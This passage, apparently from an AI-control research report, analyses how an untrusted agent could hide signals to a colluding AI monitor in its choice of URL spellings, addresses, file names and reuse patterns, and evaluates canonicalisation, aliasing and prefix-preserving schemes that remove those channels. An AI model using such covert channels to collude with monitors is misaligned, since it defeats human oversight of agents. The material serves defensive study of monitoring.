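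Their normalizer changes the traffic, not just the monitor's copy. For an agent, the equivalent is to convert the strings in a command before it runs, so that the tool and the monitor receive the same text. A mistake in the conversion would then tend to break the task visibly. If trusted code converted only the monitor's copy, the same mistake could mislead the monitor without anyone noticing. Once a task is complete, however, only the copy in the transcript can be converted.

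### How many spellings each conversion merges

Standards define a canonical form, or a way to construct one, for most of the strings in an agent's transcript. The table shows one conversion of each kind and how many spellings it reduces to one. The number of bits is the most information that the choice of spelling could have carried.

| String | Before | After | Spellings merged | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
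| URL | `HTTPS://Files.Example.com:443/%70rices.csv` | `https://files.example.com/prices.csv` | 4.8 billion | 32.2 |
| IPv4 address | `0xC0000228` | `192.0.2.40` | 120 | 6.9 |
| IPv6 address | `2001:0DB8:0:0:1::1` | `2001:db8::1:0:0:1` | 69,632 | 16.1 |
| File path | `/tmp/./prices.csv` | `/tmp/prices.csv` | No fixed number | Depends on permitted length |
| Digest with 24 letters | `9F2C...E08B` | `9f2c...e08b` | 16.8 million | 24 |
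| Base64, 4 spare bits | `Zh==` | `Zg==` | 16 | 4 |
| Base64, 2 spare bits | `Zm9=` | `Zm8=` | 4 | 2 |
| Python package | `Example_CSV` | `example-csv` | 3,072 | 11.6 |
| Host with a Cyrillic letter | `exаmple.com` | `xn--exmple-4nf.com` | 2 | 1 |

### URLs

Berners-Lee (2005), in *URI Generic Syntax*, arranges the ways of comparing two URLs as a ladder. (The document is the internet standard RFC 3986. A URI is a slightly broader category than a URL.) The bottom rung compares the URLs character by character. The next uses rules that apply to every URL:

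- Put the scheme (such as `https`) and the host in lowercase.
- Remove the path segments `.` (which means "here") and `..`.
- Decode unnecessary percent-encoding, in which a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits stand for a character. For example, `%70` becomes `p`.

The third rung adds rules specific to each scheme. For `http`, the default port is 80 and an empty path means `/`, so `http://example.com`, `http://example.com/`, `http://example.com:/` and `http://example.com:80/` are equivalent. Replacing all four with one spelling removes the 2 bits that the choice among them could carry. Berners-Lee warns that `http://example.com/?` may not be equivalent to these, even though nothing follows the question mark.

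The top rung depends on how the server behaves. A web crawler that is redirected from `/data` to `/data/` will probably treat the two as the same from then on. This is riskier in a transcript because the agent may control the server, so it would be safer for a converter to stop at the third rung.

According to Berners-Lee, a comparison should miss as few matches as possible but must never treat different resources as the same. Applied to a transcript, this rule makes preserving evidence a higher priority than removing hidden signals.

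In the table's URL, the 5 letters of `https` and the 15 letters of the host can each be capital or small, which gives 2²⁰ combinations. The agent can omit the port, write a colon with no number, or write `:443`, the default for `https`. In `prices.csv`, each of the 9 letters can appear plainly or percent-encoded, and the full stop can appear plainly, as `%2E` or as `%2e`, which gives 2⁹ × 3 = 1,536 options. The total count is 2²⁰ × 3 × 1,536, or about 4.8 billion. The earlier figure of 10 bits covered only the capitals in `example.com`.

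The 4.8 billion figure is too low because an agent can insert `./` into the path as many times as the length limit allows. It can also add a fragment, the part of a URL after a `#`. Berners-Lee recommends ignoring fragments when comparing URLs to choose a network action, such as a download. Trusted code can therefore drop the fragment from a `curl` command, but a web page opened in a browser may use the fragment.

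### IP addresses

People usually write an IPv4 address as four decimal numbers. Berners-Lee allows only this form in URLs but warns that many programs accept others. Some of these forms combine the last two, last three or all four parts into one larger number, so 192.0.2.40 can also be written as 192.0.552, 192.552 or 3221226024. Some programs also read each part as decimal, octal (base 8) or hexadecimal, which gives the address 3⁴ + 3³ + 3² + 3 = 120 spellings, not counting extra leading zeros or capital letters.

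Berners-Lee advises converting an address to its numeric value before filtering, rather than checking how the text begins or ends. If trusted code then prints the address from that number, nothing of the original spelling remains. This is safer than a list of corrections, which may miss an unforeseen variant. Mazurczyk, Wendzel and colleagues (2018), in *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens*, warn that covert communicators can probe a warden with fixed rules and find a method that the rules miss. Their own warden periodically changes its active rules at random. A program that converts short strings can apply every rule each time, but its rules could still have gaps, so printing from a parsed value is preferable wherever possible.

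IPv6 addresses are longer, with eight groups of up to four hexadecimal digits. *A Recommendation for IPv6 Address Text Representation* (Kawamura and Kawashima, 2010) begins with eight spellings of one address, so the choice of spelling can carry 3 bits. Leading zeros are optional, letters can be capital or small, and one double colon can replace one or more neighbouring groups of zeros. Together, these options give the same address 69,632 spellings.

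The canonical form of an IPv6 address uses lowercase letters, drops leading zeros and replaces the longest run of zero groups (the first, if there is a tie) with a double colon. A single zero group stays as `0`. Programs should write addresses this way but must still accept every other valid spelling. The standard therefore doesn't stop an agent from writing an unusual spelling, and trusted code has to convert it.

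### Digests, encoded data and package names

In a SHA-256 digest, the type in the example transcript, an average of 24 of the 64 digits are letters, and each can be a capital or a small letter without changing the value. The `sha256sum` program always prints small letters, but an agent that types an expected digest can choose. Either case will do as the canonical form, provided that every digest uses it. (Kawamura and Kawashima chose small letters for IPv6, while Berners-Lee chose capitals for percent-encoding.)

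Credentials and files often appear in base64, which encodes every three bytes of data as four printable characters of 6 bits each. If one byte is left over at the end, its 8 bits need two characters, which hold 12 bits, so 4 are spare. If two bytes are left over, their 16 bits need three characters, leaving 2 spare. Equals signs fill the rest of the final group of four characters. The letter `f` becomes `Zg==`, but a decoder that ignores the spare bits will also decode `Zh==` as `f`.

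*The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) forbids encoders to add line breaks unless another specification calls for them. Its draft revision (Josefsson, 2025) requires encoders to set the spare bits to zero and lets decoders reject text that breaks this rule. Without that requirement, base64 has no canonical form. Josefsson also warns that spare bits and the letter case of hexadecimal text can leak information or make equal values compare as different.

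The spare bits can carry at most 4 hidden bits per encoded string, however long the string is. A decoder that skips characters outside the base64 alphabet creates a much larger channel, because an agent can add any number of these characters. Josefsson calls this a covert channel and requires decoders to reject such characters by default. Trusted code can close both channels by decoding the text and encoding it again.

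PEP 503, a specification for Python package indexes, puts package names in lowercase and replaces any run of hyphens, underscores and full stops with one hyphen. Even without repeated separators, `example-csv` has 3,072 possible spellings, because its 10 letters allow 1,024 combinations of case and there are three possible separators. The rule doesn't correct misspellings, so `exmaple-csv` remains different from `example-csv` and the monitor still sees that warning sign.

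### Look-alike letters

The host `exаmple.com` in the table contains a Cyrillic letter that looks like the Latin `a`, so it is a different name from `example.com` and can have a different owner. A rule that merged names by appearance would destroy the evidence of that difference.

UTS 39, a Unicode security standard, defines a way to detect names that look alike. Software replaces each character with a standard substitute shared by the characters that look like it. The result is called a "skeleton", and people may confuse two different names that have the same one. The skeleton is for comparison only. A monitor that saw it in place of the original host name would mistake the false name for the real one.

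The safe conversion writes the name in ASCII, a basic character set whose only letters are unaccented Latin ones. SuikaWiki's *URI ID* quotes a rule for comparing URLs that converts international host names to ASCII, then lowercases the scheme and host, then standardises percent-encoding. The Cyrillic version becomes `xn--exmple-4nf.com`, which is easy to tell apart from the original. The conversion also removes the choice between the Unicode and ASCII spellings of one host. Trusted code can compare skeletons separately and notify the monitor if the host resembles a known one.

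### Conversions that change the meaning

Some differences that look harmless are unsafe to remove. Berners-Lee assumes that every part of a URL except the scheme and host is case-sensitive unless the scheme defines it otherwise. On a server that distinguishes `/Reports` from `/reports`, converting both to lowercase could give a public page and a private page the same URL. Linux also normally distinguishes case in file names, while Windows normally doesn't.

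Reordering the parameters after the question mark in a URL is also risky. Many services treat `?year=2026&region=north` and `?region=north&year=2026` alike. But some requests repeat a parameter, and services differ in whether they use the first value, the last or all of them. Sorting `?action=view&action=delete` could then mislead the monitor about which action the server performed. The general URL standard doesn't permit reordering, so trusted code needs a rule for the particular service. Without one, the order of five different parameters can hide as much information as the order of the five downloads counted earlier.

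It is also unsafe to decode every percent-encoded character in a URL. A slash separates two parts of a path, while `%2F` can be a slash inside one part. Berners-Lee therefore requires programs to split a URL into its components before decoding them. Even then, a converter should decode only characters that have no special role.

Similarly, a service that decodes a Base64 token may treat `Zh==` and `Zg==` as equivalent, but one that compares the text directly may accept only one of them. Whether a converter can safely replace one with the other depends on how the recipient uses the string.

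#### Links that change between check and use

The text of a file path doesn't by itself determine which file a program will open, because the path may include a symbolic link, a directory entry that points to another location. Suppose `/tmp/build` is a link to `/srv/app/current`. Simplifying the text of `/tmp/build/../prices.csv` gives `/tmp/prices.csv`. But Linux follows the link before going up one level, so it opens `/srv/app/prices.csv`.

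Trusted code therefore has to ask the operating system where the path leads, and the answer depends on the machine and the time. Checking before or after the command runs is unreliable because the agent or something else may change the link in between. It is more reliable for trusted code to open the file itself, record which file it opened and give the agent's command access to that open file.

Network wardens also differ in how much information they need. Lewandowski and colleagues distinguish a stateless warden, which needs only the packet and the specification, from a stateful one, which stores information about earlier packets, and a network-aware one, which also has a map of the network. Lowercasing a host requires no stored information or map, while resolving a path requires knowing the state of the file system when the path is used.

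A monitor also can't tell from a canonical URL what the server returned. Berners-Lee notes that the same URL may later give different information, or none. A monitor that reviews a download the next day therefore needs a digest that trusted code recorded at the time of the download.

#### Parsers that disagree

Programs can read the same URL differently, so the converter and the agent's tool may resolve it to different locations. Berners-Lee mentions programs that fail to remove `.` and `..` from complete URLs, and others that do not distinguish the path from the text after a question mark.

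Backslashes cause a more serious disagreement. A browser that follows the URL standard of WHATWG, a group that maintains web specifications, treats the backslash in `https://example.com\@example.net/` as a slash and contacts example.com. Berners-Lee's standard doesn't allow a raw backslash in a URL. But a program that splits this URL with the standard's pattern, without first checking that the URL is valid, will treat `example.com\` as a user name and example.net as the host. If the converter and the tool treat the backslash differently, the monitor sees the wrong owner.

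IPv4 addresses have the same problem. A program that treats a number with a leading zero as octal reads `192.0.2.050` as 192.0.2.40, while a program that ignores the zero reads it as 192.0.2.50. If the first address belongs to the reporting service and the second to the payroll server, the canonical form can hide a theft by recording the wrong address.

The converter can use the same parser as the tool, but an agent may use several tools whose parsers differ. Trusted code could also run the string through more than one parser and refuse it if they disagree. Converting the command before it runs also helps, because the tool then receives an ordinary URL that parsers are much less likely to read differently. Handley and colleagues used this arrangement for network traffic.

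### When an odd spelling is evidence

An unusual spelling can suggest that the agent is hiding something. The outside address 203.0.113.40 can also be written as `0xCB007128`, which a reader is less likely to recognise. Berners-Lee gives another example, in which a URL begins with `cnn.example.com` but leads to 10.0.0.1, because everything before an `@` is a user name. Converting the address or showing only the true host reveals the real destination. But the monitor then can't see that the agent wrote something misleading, which may be evidence of its intent.

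Kawamura and Kawashima give reasons for and against keeping the original spelling. A system that removes extra zeros from an address may produce an unexpected result if someone entered them for a reason. On the other hand, if an engineer rewrites addresses in a longer form, auditors who compare the network's settings from day to day may spend their time on "why the extra zeros were put in" instead of on real problems.

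Trusted code can show the canonical form and add a flag if the original spelling was misleading. An on/off flag leaves the policy up to one bit of choice, so separate flags for ten strings leave up to ten bits. A single flag for the whole transcript is safer. Trusted code can send the original spellings to a human reviewer or to a simple program that can't collude.

The policy can send this bit easily, because it can raise the flag by writing a harmless address in an odd way, without contacting an outside machine. The flag therefore needs consequences outside the monitor, such as a human review whenever it appears.

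Reviews are practical only if honest agents rarely trigger the flag. Lantern's summary of *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation* (2015) describes a test that looked for traffic disguised as ordinary web browsing by flagging PDF files with an invalid structure. Across three sets of campus traffic containing 10,847 PDF transfers, false positives reached 43%, because malformed PDFs are common in honest traffic. URLs are much simpler than PDFs, so their rate may differ, but flagging every departure from canonical form would probably also produce too many false positives.

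A frequent flag also lets the policy send more hidden information. If 43% of honest transcripts trigger the flag, a policy that matches this frequency can send an average of 0.99 bits per transcript. At 1%, the average is 0.08 bits. The flag should therefore ignore capitals in a host name and a missing final slash, but report a false host before an `@`, a look-alike letter or an IP address written as a single number. Developers would need to count how often such strings occur in ordinary transcripts before relying on the flag.

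Trusted code could instead refuse misleading spellings and make the agent try again, much as Josefsson lets decoders reject base64 with nonzero spare bits. If the monitor can see the refusal, the policy can signal one bit by choosing whether to trigger it, as with a flag. The policy can signal more by varying how many times it repeats the refused attempt, so failed attempts should go only to the separate reviewer.

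### Different things remain different

Berners-Lee notes that the owner of two domain names can serve the same resource from both. Comparing the text of the two URLs cannot show that they lead to the same resource. A program would need full knowledge or control of both resources to find out.

Lewandowski and colleagues found a similar limit in IPv6 packets. A packet can list routers to pass through, and a sender could replace each 128-bit address with arbitrary data. Their warden checks the listed addresses against its information about the network. Even when wardens at both ends make these checks, a sender who knows the network can still signal through the order of legitimate router addresses. With r routers to choose from, each address carries log₂(r) bits, so 16 routers allow 4 bits per address instead of 128.

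In the example transcript, canonical spelling removes 10 of the 28.9 bits counted earlier and leaves 18.9. `files.example.com` and `mirror.example.com` are already in canonical form, as are the names of the four packages that can read the price list. So is every name the agent could have given the summary file.

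## Analysis of schemes that replace strings with aliases or descriptions

To remove more of the policy's choice than canonical spelling does, trusted code has to replace the strings themselves.

Most schemes for replacing strings come from people who share logs. A network operator may want outside analysts to study its traffic without learning who sent it, so it replaces the real names and addresses with labels that readers can't trace back to the originals. In a transcript, the replacement should also keep what the monitor sees the same when the policy picks a different equivalent string. A scheme can hide the originals and still fail this test. If a secret code always turns `summary-4471.json` into `k7` and `summary-4472.json` into `p3`, nobody can recover the names, but the monitor can still tell them apart.

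People who share logs also worry about planted records. *Anonymization Techniques for URLs and Filenames* (Kuenning and Miller, 2003) describes an attacker who creates traffic with a recognisable timing or size while someone is recording the log, then finds this traffic in the anonymised version and uses it to decode other records. Kuenning and Miller see no practical defence except to withhold the log or release only the most basic information. Planting records is easier for a policy, which writes nearly every command in its own transcript, than for their attacker, who has to slip a few records into someone else's log.

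### Blanking and truncation

The crudest scheme replaces every value of a field with one constant, such as 0.0.0.0 for all IP addresses. Slagell, Lakkaraju and Luo call this "black marker" anonymisation in their paper on *FLAIM*, a tool for anonymising logs. It removes any signal carried by the choice of string, but the monitor can no longer tell any harmless string in the example from its harmful counterpart. Boschi and Trammell (2011), in *IP Flow Anonymization Support*, recommend removing addresses completely only when the analysis doesn't need to distinguish hosts or networks. Replacing each value with a label for its type helps little. According to *Proteus* (2026), a paper on device logs, labels such as `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>` prevent disclosure but destroy the log's usefulness in an investigation.

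Truncation keeps the part of a string that identifies a group and deletes the rest. Cutting the last 8 bits from an IPv4 address turns both 192.0.2.40 and 192.0.2.41 into 192.0.2.0. This removes the policy's choice between the two reporting machines, but the monitor still sees an address in the company's range. The right-hand end of a domain name identifies the owner, so truncation removes the left-hand end, and `files.example.com` and `mirror.example.com` both become `example.com`. A path loses its last part, so `/tmp/summary-4471.json` becomes `/tmp/`.

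Truncation works fairly well in the example, but only because the cuts fall in the right places. If the payroll server's address is 192.0.2.50, it also becomes 192.0.2.0. The monitor can't see which temporary file the agent sent in line 7. Package names have no natural place to cut. Barber and Denis (2026) describe a similar problem for privacy in *Methods for IP Address Encryption and Obfuscation*. Keeping only the first 24 bits of an address may hide one user or thousands, depending on how the network allocates its addresses.

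Slagell and colleagues treat blanking and truncation as special cases of partitioning, which divides the possible values into groups and replaces each value with its group's standard representative. Partitioning meets the removal demand whenever equivalent strings are in the same group. The groups can also be based on meaning instead of position. For port numbers, which direct a message to a particular program on a machine, Slagell and colleagues replace everything below 1024 with 0 and everything else with 65535. The lower ports are privileged and the higher ones mostly temporary, so the group is an early example of an evidence attribute. This replacement reduces 16 bits to 1, but if a machine runs a file-sharing program on port 7777 and a web server on port 8080, both port numbers become 65535, and an analyst may not be able to separate the two programs' traffic.

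### Numbering by first appearance

Aliases such as HOST_1 and HOST_2 distinguish things without naming them. The simplest way to assign them is to number them in order of first appearance. Kuenning and Miller explain that no consistent alias scheme can reveal less than this numbering, because a reader can renumber any scheme's labels in the same way.

In the example, the policy chooses each package, host, address and file name once, and numbering removes all of those choices. It removes a much smaller share when the policy makes the same choice repeatedly. If an agent can download each of ten files from either `files` or `mirror`, there are 2¹⁰ combinations, which can carry 10 bits. Numbering merges each combination only with the one that swaps the two hosts throughout, so 512 patterns remain, which can carry 9 bits. In general, numbering n equivalent strings removes at most log₂(n!) bits,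 however often they appear. With four mirrors and ten downloads, it removes 4.6 of 20 bits.

To remove the rest of the hidden signal, trusted code has to give equivalent hosts the same alias. If `files` and `mirror` are both HOST_1, all 1,024 combinations look the same. The monitor then can't see that the agent switched between hosts, but this doesn't matter if the hosts hold the same files.

The scheme has to convert strings to canonical form before numbering them. Otherwise `FILES.example.com` and `files.example.com` would get different numbers, and the policy could vary the spelling to control whether the monitor sees one host or two.

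### Keyed pseudonyms and fresh mappings

Numbering strings requires a table of every string seen so far. On a log of 4.3 million web requests, Kuenning and Miller's program used 95 MB of memory with such a table, but 1.9 MB when it computed each label from the string and a secret key. A single transcript is far too short for this difference to matter, but many existing tools compute labels instead of numbering strings, and developers may want to reuse those tools.

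Aliases are usually made by hashing the original string. For log data, *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) describes joining a secret value to each string, hashing the result and adding a prefix such as `host_` or `user_`. *AnonShield* (2026) uses a keyed hash to replace addresses, URLs, digests and credentials in security reports. The same string gets the same label in every document as long as the key stays the same.

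A hash computed without a secret hides little. There are only 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so anyone can hash them all and look up a label, as Slagell and colleagues note. *AnonLFI 2.0* (2025) lists this fault in the tool's first version, which also cut its labels to ten characters and so risked giving two different strings the same label. Giving each distinct string its own number avoids such collisions, which could make a stranger's host look like the company's in a transcript.

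An unkeyed hash also does nothing to prevent collusion. The 10,000 possible names for the summary file still produce 10,000 labels, and both the policy and the monitor can compute them. A secret key prevents them from computing the labels, but if trusted code uses the same key for every transcript, each name still has its own permanent label.

*Proteus* shows how permanent labels leak information over time. Someone who captures several copies of a log can notice that one label appears during office hours, next to work activity, and build a profile without learning the email address behind it. Similarly, a monitor that reads many transcripts, or is later trained on them, could learn which labels usually accompany which actions.

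If trusted code draws a new key for each transcript, every possible file name has the same chance of getting any label. This meets the removal requirement for a name that the policy chooses once. Numbering names from 1 in each transcript has the same effect and needs no key.

If each run uses a fresh mapping, a monitor cannot see that an agent contacted the same outside address in five different runs. Slagell and colleagues raise a similar objection to a proposal to change keys between log repositories, since analysts could no longer match records across them. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as security investigators, anonymises its database consistently so that queries can still match records by IP address. Trusted code can compare the original addresses across runs and report "seen in earlier runs", although the policy can then influence this attribute by reusing or avoiding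 an address.

### CryptoPAn, bit by bit

Random labels hide which addresses belong to the same network. Xu, Fan and colleagues developed a scheme, now known as CryptoPAn, that preserves this relationship (*Prefix-Preserving IP Address Anonymization*, 2002). If two addresses share exactly their first k bits, so do their replacements.

The scheme goes through an address from left to right and either flips each bit or leaves it alone. The decision for bit i depends only on the original bits before it:

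a′ᵢ = aᵢ ⊕ f(a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Here aᵢ is the original bit, a′ᵢ is the new one, and f gives 1 if the bit should be flipped and 0 if it should be left alone. The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Xu and colleagues prove that every prefix-preserving mapping has this form. To compute f, CryptoPAn pads the earlier bits to a fixed length, encrypts them with a secret key and takes the last bit of the result.

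The IETF draft specification *ipcrypt* (2026) has a mode that works the same way but combines two encryptions to compute f. In its published test values, two addresses from one network are encrypted under the same key: 10.0.0.129 becomes 19.214.210.80, and 10.0.0.234 becomes 19.214.210.30. The table shows the last 8 of each address's 32 bits.

| Bit | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
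| 129, original | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flip? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 80, result | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 234, original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30, result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first 25 bits of the two addresses are identical, so they have the same flips, and 10.0.0 (the first 24 bits) becomes 19.214.210 in both. The addresses differ at bit 26, but the bits before it match, so the flip is the same and the results also differ there. From bit 27 onwards, the earlier bits no longer match, so the two sets of flips are unrelated.

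How much choice this leaves depends on what else is in the transcript. Suppose all 256 addresses in the company's range are equivalent and the transcript already contains one of them. The policy's choice of a second address can carry 8 bits if the monitor sees it unchanged. With a fresh CryptoPAn key, the monitor learns only how many leading bits the two addresses share, from 24 to 32. These nine possibilities leave 3.2 bits. Numbering the addresses would show only whether they are the same, which leaves 1 bit.

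The extra 2.2 bits provide little evidence. Line 7 of the example contains a single address, and its replacement doesn't show whether the original was inside the company's range. Prefixes help network researchers, who study routing or group machines by network. They could also help a monitor notice an agent probing many neighbouring addresses, but trusted code can report that directly.

The scheme is also weaker against a reader who already knows the real address behind one replacement. If a second replacement matches the first for exactly k bits, the reader learns the first k + 1 bits of the second real address, because the real addresses must also match for k bits and differ at the next. In the table, k is 25, so a reader who knows that 19.214.210.80 stands for 10.0.0.129 learns the first 26 bits of the other address. Xu and colleagues show that every prefix-preserving scheme has this weakness.

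CryptoPAn was designed partly to improve on TCPdpriv, an older tool that built a table as it read each trace and so replaced the same address differently in different traces. Sites that share a CryptoPAn key can produce matching replacements. For transcripts, TCPdpriv's inconsistency is an advantage, and CryptoPAn is inconsistent in the same way if trusted code changes the key for each transcript.

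### Paths and domain names

Paths and domain names are hierarchies, so trusted code can alias them level by level. `/tmp/prices.csv` and `/tmp/summary-4471.json` become DIR_1/FILE_1 and DIR_1/FILE_2, and the monitor can see that they are in the same directory. The code must alias domain names from right to left, so that the deceptive host `files.example.com.example.net` falls under the alias for `example.net`, not the one for `example.com`.

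Kuenning and Miller alias each part of a URL or path separately, and a part such as `cgi` gets the same number wherever it occurs. This could confuse a monitor, since `example` and `com` in the deceptive host would have the same numbers as in the company's own name. Users of their tool can also write "pass" rules, which leave matching text readable, and "clean" rules, which hide it. Text that matches no rule is hidden.

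When Douceur and Bolosky released data on files at Microsoft, they hashed directory and file names but published a key to 8 common directory names and the 1,000 most common file extensions. A similar key for a monitor could cover directories with a known role, such as the one whose contents a web server publishes.

Aliases that preserve a directory hierarchy also preserve its depth. If the agent can create its own subdirectories, it can choose the number of levels and use that number to carry a hidden signal. For a path the agent invented, the scheme should therefore replace everything below the agent's starting directory with a single number.

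### Typed aliases with evidence attributes

None of these aliases tells the monitor what it most needs to know, such as whether a host belongs to the company. Evidence attributes add those facts. A typed alias shows the kind of thing, a number and the attributes that trusted code has computed. Line 7 would become:

```
7  command  curl -H "Authorization: Bearer CREDENTIAL_1"
              -d @FILE_3 https://ADDRESS_1/reports
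   CREDENTIAL_1  may only post reports; company's own; sent to issuing service
   FILE_3        temporary directory; written in this task
   ADDRESS_1     company network; reporting service
```

If the agent sent the file to 203.0.113.40 instead, the last line would read "outside the company network", and the credential would show the wrong destination.

A scheme could replace a misspelled package name with "PACKAGE_1: not in lockfile, one letter from a popular name". (A lockfile lists the exact package versions that a project installs.) The program that compares the names has to count a swap of two neighbouring letters as one change, or it may miss a common kind of misspelling. If it counted only inserted, deleted and replaced letters, `exmaple-csv` would be two changes away from `example-csv`.

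Barber and Denis recommend storing facts such as an address's location and network operator when the log is made, because a later lookup may give a different answer. The same applies to packages, since a package name registered a day before the agent installed it may look well established by the time someone reviews the transcript.

The next table compares seven treatments of the example. All start from canonical spelling, with 17.3 bits of choice in the strings. The order of the steps adds 1.6 bits to every row. The lockfile contains all four packages that can read the price list. The pseudonyms are invented.

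| Treatment | Package | Summary file | Reporting address | Bits left in strings | Removal | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical spelling only | `example-csv` | `/tmp/summary-4471.json` | `192.0.2.40` | 17.3 | No | Yes |
| Blanking | PACKAGE | FILE | ADDRESS | 0 | Yes | No |
| Truncation | `example-csv` | `/tmp/` | `192.0.2.0` | 2 | No | Partly |
| Numbering | PACKAGE_1 | FILE_3 | ADDRESS_1 | 0 | Yes, if used once | No |
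| Keyed hash, same key every time | `package_7c1e` | `file_e05a` | `address_93b2` | 17.3 | No | No |
| Prefix-preserving, new key | PACKAGE_1 | DIR_1/FILE_2 | `198.51.100.7` | 0 | Yes, if used once | No |
| Typed alias with attributes | PACKAGE_1, in lockfile | FILE_3, temporary directory | ADDRESS_1, company reporting service | 0 | Yes, if used once | Yes, for the listed facts |

The keyed hash with a permanent key is the worst of these schemes. It hides the evidence from an honest monitor, but a colluding monitor can still tell every choice apart. With a new key for each transcript, its results would be the same as those in the row for numbering.

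### What to show for each kind of string

| Kind | What the monitor sees | What trusted code needs |
|---|---|---|
| URL | Who owns the host, what sort of resource it is, a number | A list of known hosts and sensitive resources |
| IP address | Inside or outside, which service, a number | A map of the company's network |
| File path | The directory's role, a number | The resolved path at the time of use |
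| Hash | Match, mismatch or no reference | The publisher's digest |
| Package name | In the lockfile or not, near miss or not, a number | The lockfile and a list of popular names |
| Credential | Type, owner and destination | The company's record of its credentials |
| Invented name | A number | A record of what the agent created |

Replacing hashes loses the least information, because a monitor only needs to know whether a hash matches the publisher's digest, and trusted code can get that digest itself. The comparison also needs a third result, "no reference", for files with no published digest, such as the agent's own summary. This result could still carry a hidden signal, because a policy may be able to choose between a download that has a published digest and one that doesn't.

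In the earlier case of the emailed API key, the three facts would let the monitor distinguish a real key from an invented one. It would see "payment service key, company's own, sent outside" for the real key and "matches no stored credential, sent outside" for the invented one.

A number can replace a name the agent invented, but a name that came from the environment can be evidence. Opening `passwords.txt` is different from opening `notes.txt`. Kuenning and Miller found path names useful for studying mail files and temporary files separately. Trusted code therefore has to record which files existed before the task began and give the sensitive ones an attribute that describes their role.

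### What survives every alias

Boschi and Trammell note that swapping each address for another preserves the number of different addresses, which an agent can sometimes choose freely. If an agent saves intermediate results ten times and may use an old or a new temporary file each time, there are 115,975 possible patterns of reuse, enough to encode 16.8 bits. Most tasks would allow far fewer patterns, because overwriting a file can destroy something the agent still needs.

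Numbering files in order of appearance hides some of the order at first but may reveal it later. Five downloads become FILE_1 to FILE_5 whatever their order, so all 120 possible orders initially look the same. But if the agent later lists the same files alphabetically in one command, the sequence of their numbers reveals the original order, which can carry 6.9 bits. Trusted code can avoid this by numbering the files alphabetically or by showing independent steps in a standard order.

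The hidden information that attributes can carry adds up over a long transcript, as it does with separate flags for misleading spellings. To limit this, trusted code could report only whether the agent visited any recently created site, instead of giving each site's age, but the monitor would then not know which step the warning concerns.

The text around an alias can also reveal what it replaces. Line 2 of the example gives the version number 2.1, which may be enough to identify the package, so the table above assumes that trusted code hides it. File sizes can also be clues. According to Kuenning and Miller, most static websites of any size have a unique combination of page sizes, so a reader can recognise a site from the sizes even if every name is hidden. Clues are harder to remove from code that the agent writes, because different packages need different function calls.

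Finally, trusted code can replace only the strings it finds. Aghili, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SDLog*, explain that log anonymisers mostly search for fixed text patterns, which take manual work to write and often miss variations between systems. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) warns that a single missed name defeats the protection. A command that assembles a URL from several pieces contains no complete URL to find. A network proxy that carries all of the agent's connections would still detect the host the agent contacted, so attributes based on connections are more reliable than those based on the text of commands.

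### Multi-view anonymisation

*Preserving Both Privacy and Utility in Network Trace Anonymization* (Mohammady, Louafi and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem of a reader who already knows some of the records. The owner of a traffic log gives an analyst enough data to generate many versions of the log, called views. Only one view, the real one, has correct relations between addresses throughout. The analyst studies every view and the owner retrieves the report on the real one without revealing which it was.

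Their first scheme uses the fact that CryptoPAn can be applied repeatedly and reversed. The owner anonymises the log with a private key and divides it into parts, then applies CryptoPAn to each part a different number of times with a second key. A negative number means reversing it. In an example with two parts, the owner starts them at −3 and −6. The analyst produces each new view by applying CryptoPAn once more to the first part and twice more to the second:

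| View | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −3 | −6 |
| 1 | −2 | −4 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 (real) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

The analyst knows the step sizes and the second key but not the starting numbers, so they can't tell that view 3 is the real one. An analyst who planted records can still find them in every view by their times and port numbers. But the relationships between the planted addresses and those in other parts differ from view to view, and the analyst can't tell which are real.

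However, CryptoPAn's usual weakness remains within each part. A second scheme therefore puts every address in its own part, but this makes the real view somewhat easier to pick out. In tests on an internet provider's traffic, the approach leaked less than 1% of the information that CryptoPAn did. It requires more computation because the analyst has to repeat the analysis for every view.

This would hide from an AI monitor which real machines the agent contacted, even if the monitor recognised a few of them. It wouldn't prevent collusion. Mohammady and colleagues assume an analyst who is curious but follows the procedure, whereas a colluding monitor could pass every view that contains a signal. The monitor wouldn't need to know which view is real, because if the real view contains the signal, the developer will retrieve a pass.

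Developers could adapt the idea by creating views that differ only in their equivalent strings and comparing the monitor's verdicts. Every view should get the same verdict, so differences beyond the monitor's normal variation would suggest that it is responding to the policy's choice of strings. A single view with randomly chosen strings would remove the policy's choices, as a reverse firewall does for encrypted messages, so the extra views are mainly useful for testing the monitor.

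### Letting trusted code choose the strings

The policy can't signal through a choice it never makes. In the example, trusted code could make other choices besides the name of the summary file. The agent could address the reporting service by one fixed name while a proxy decides which of the two machines answers, and the same proxy could choose between `files` and `mirror`. If the lockfile lists only `example-csv` and the agent may install nothing else, the agent has no choice of package either. Together these measures remove all 17.3 bits in the strings and leave only the 1.6 bits in the order of steps.

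Ports work in the same way. An agent that starts a local server to test a web page needs a port number, and internet standards set aside 16,384 of them for temporary use, which allows 14 bits of choice. A program can let the operating system choose by asking for port 0. The policy could still restart the server until it got the number it wanted, so it is safer for trusted code to assign one port for the whole task. Temporary names raise the same issue if the agent can request several and use only one. Issuing them in sequence, and only when the agent is about to write a file, gives the agent less choice.

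The main advantage over aliases is that the monitor can read every string exactly as the tools received it, so it can detect a misspelled package or an odd host even if nobody defined an attribute for it. Developers also don't need to find and replace each occurrence of a name.

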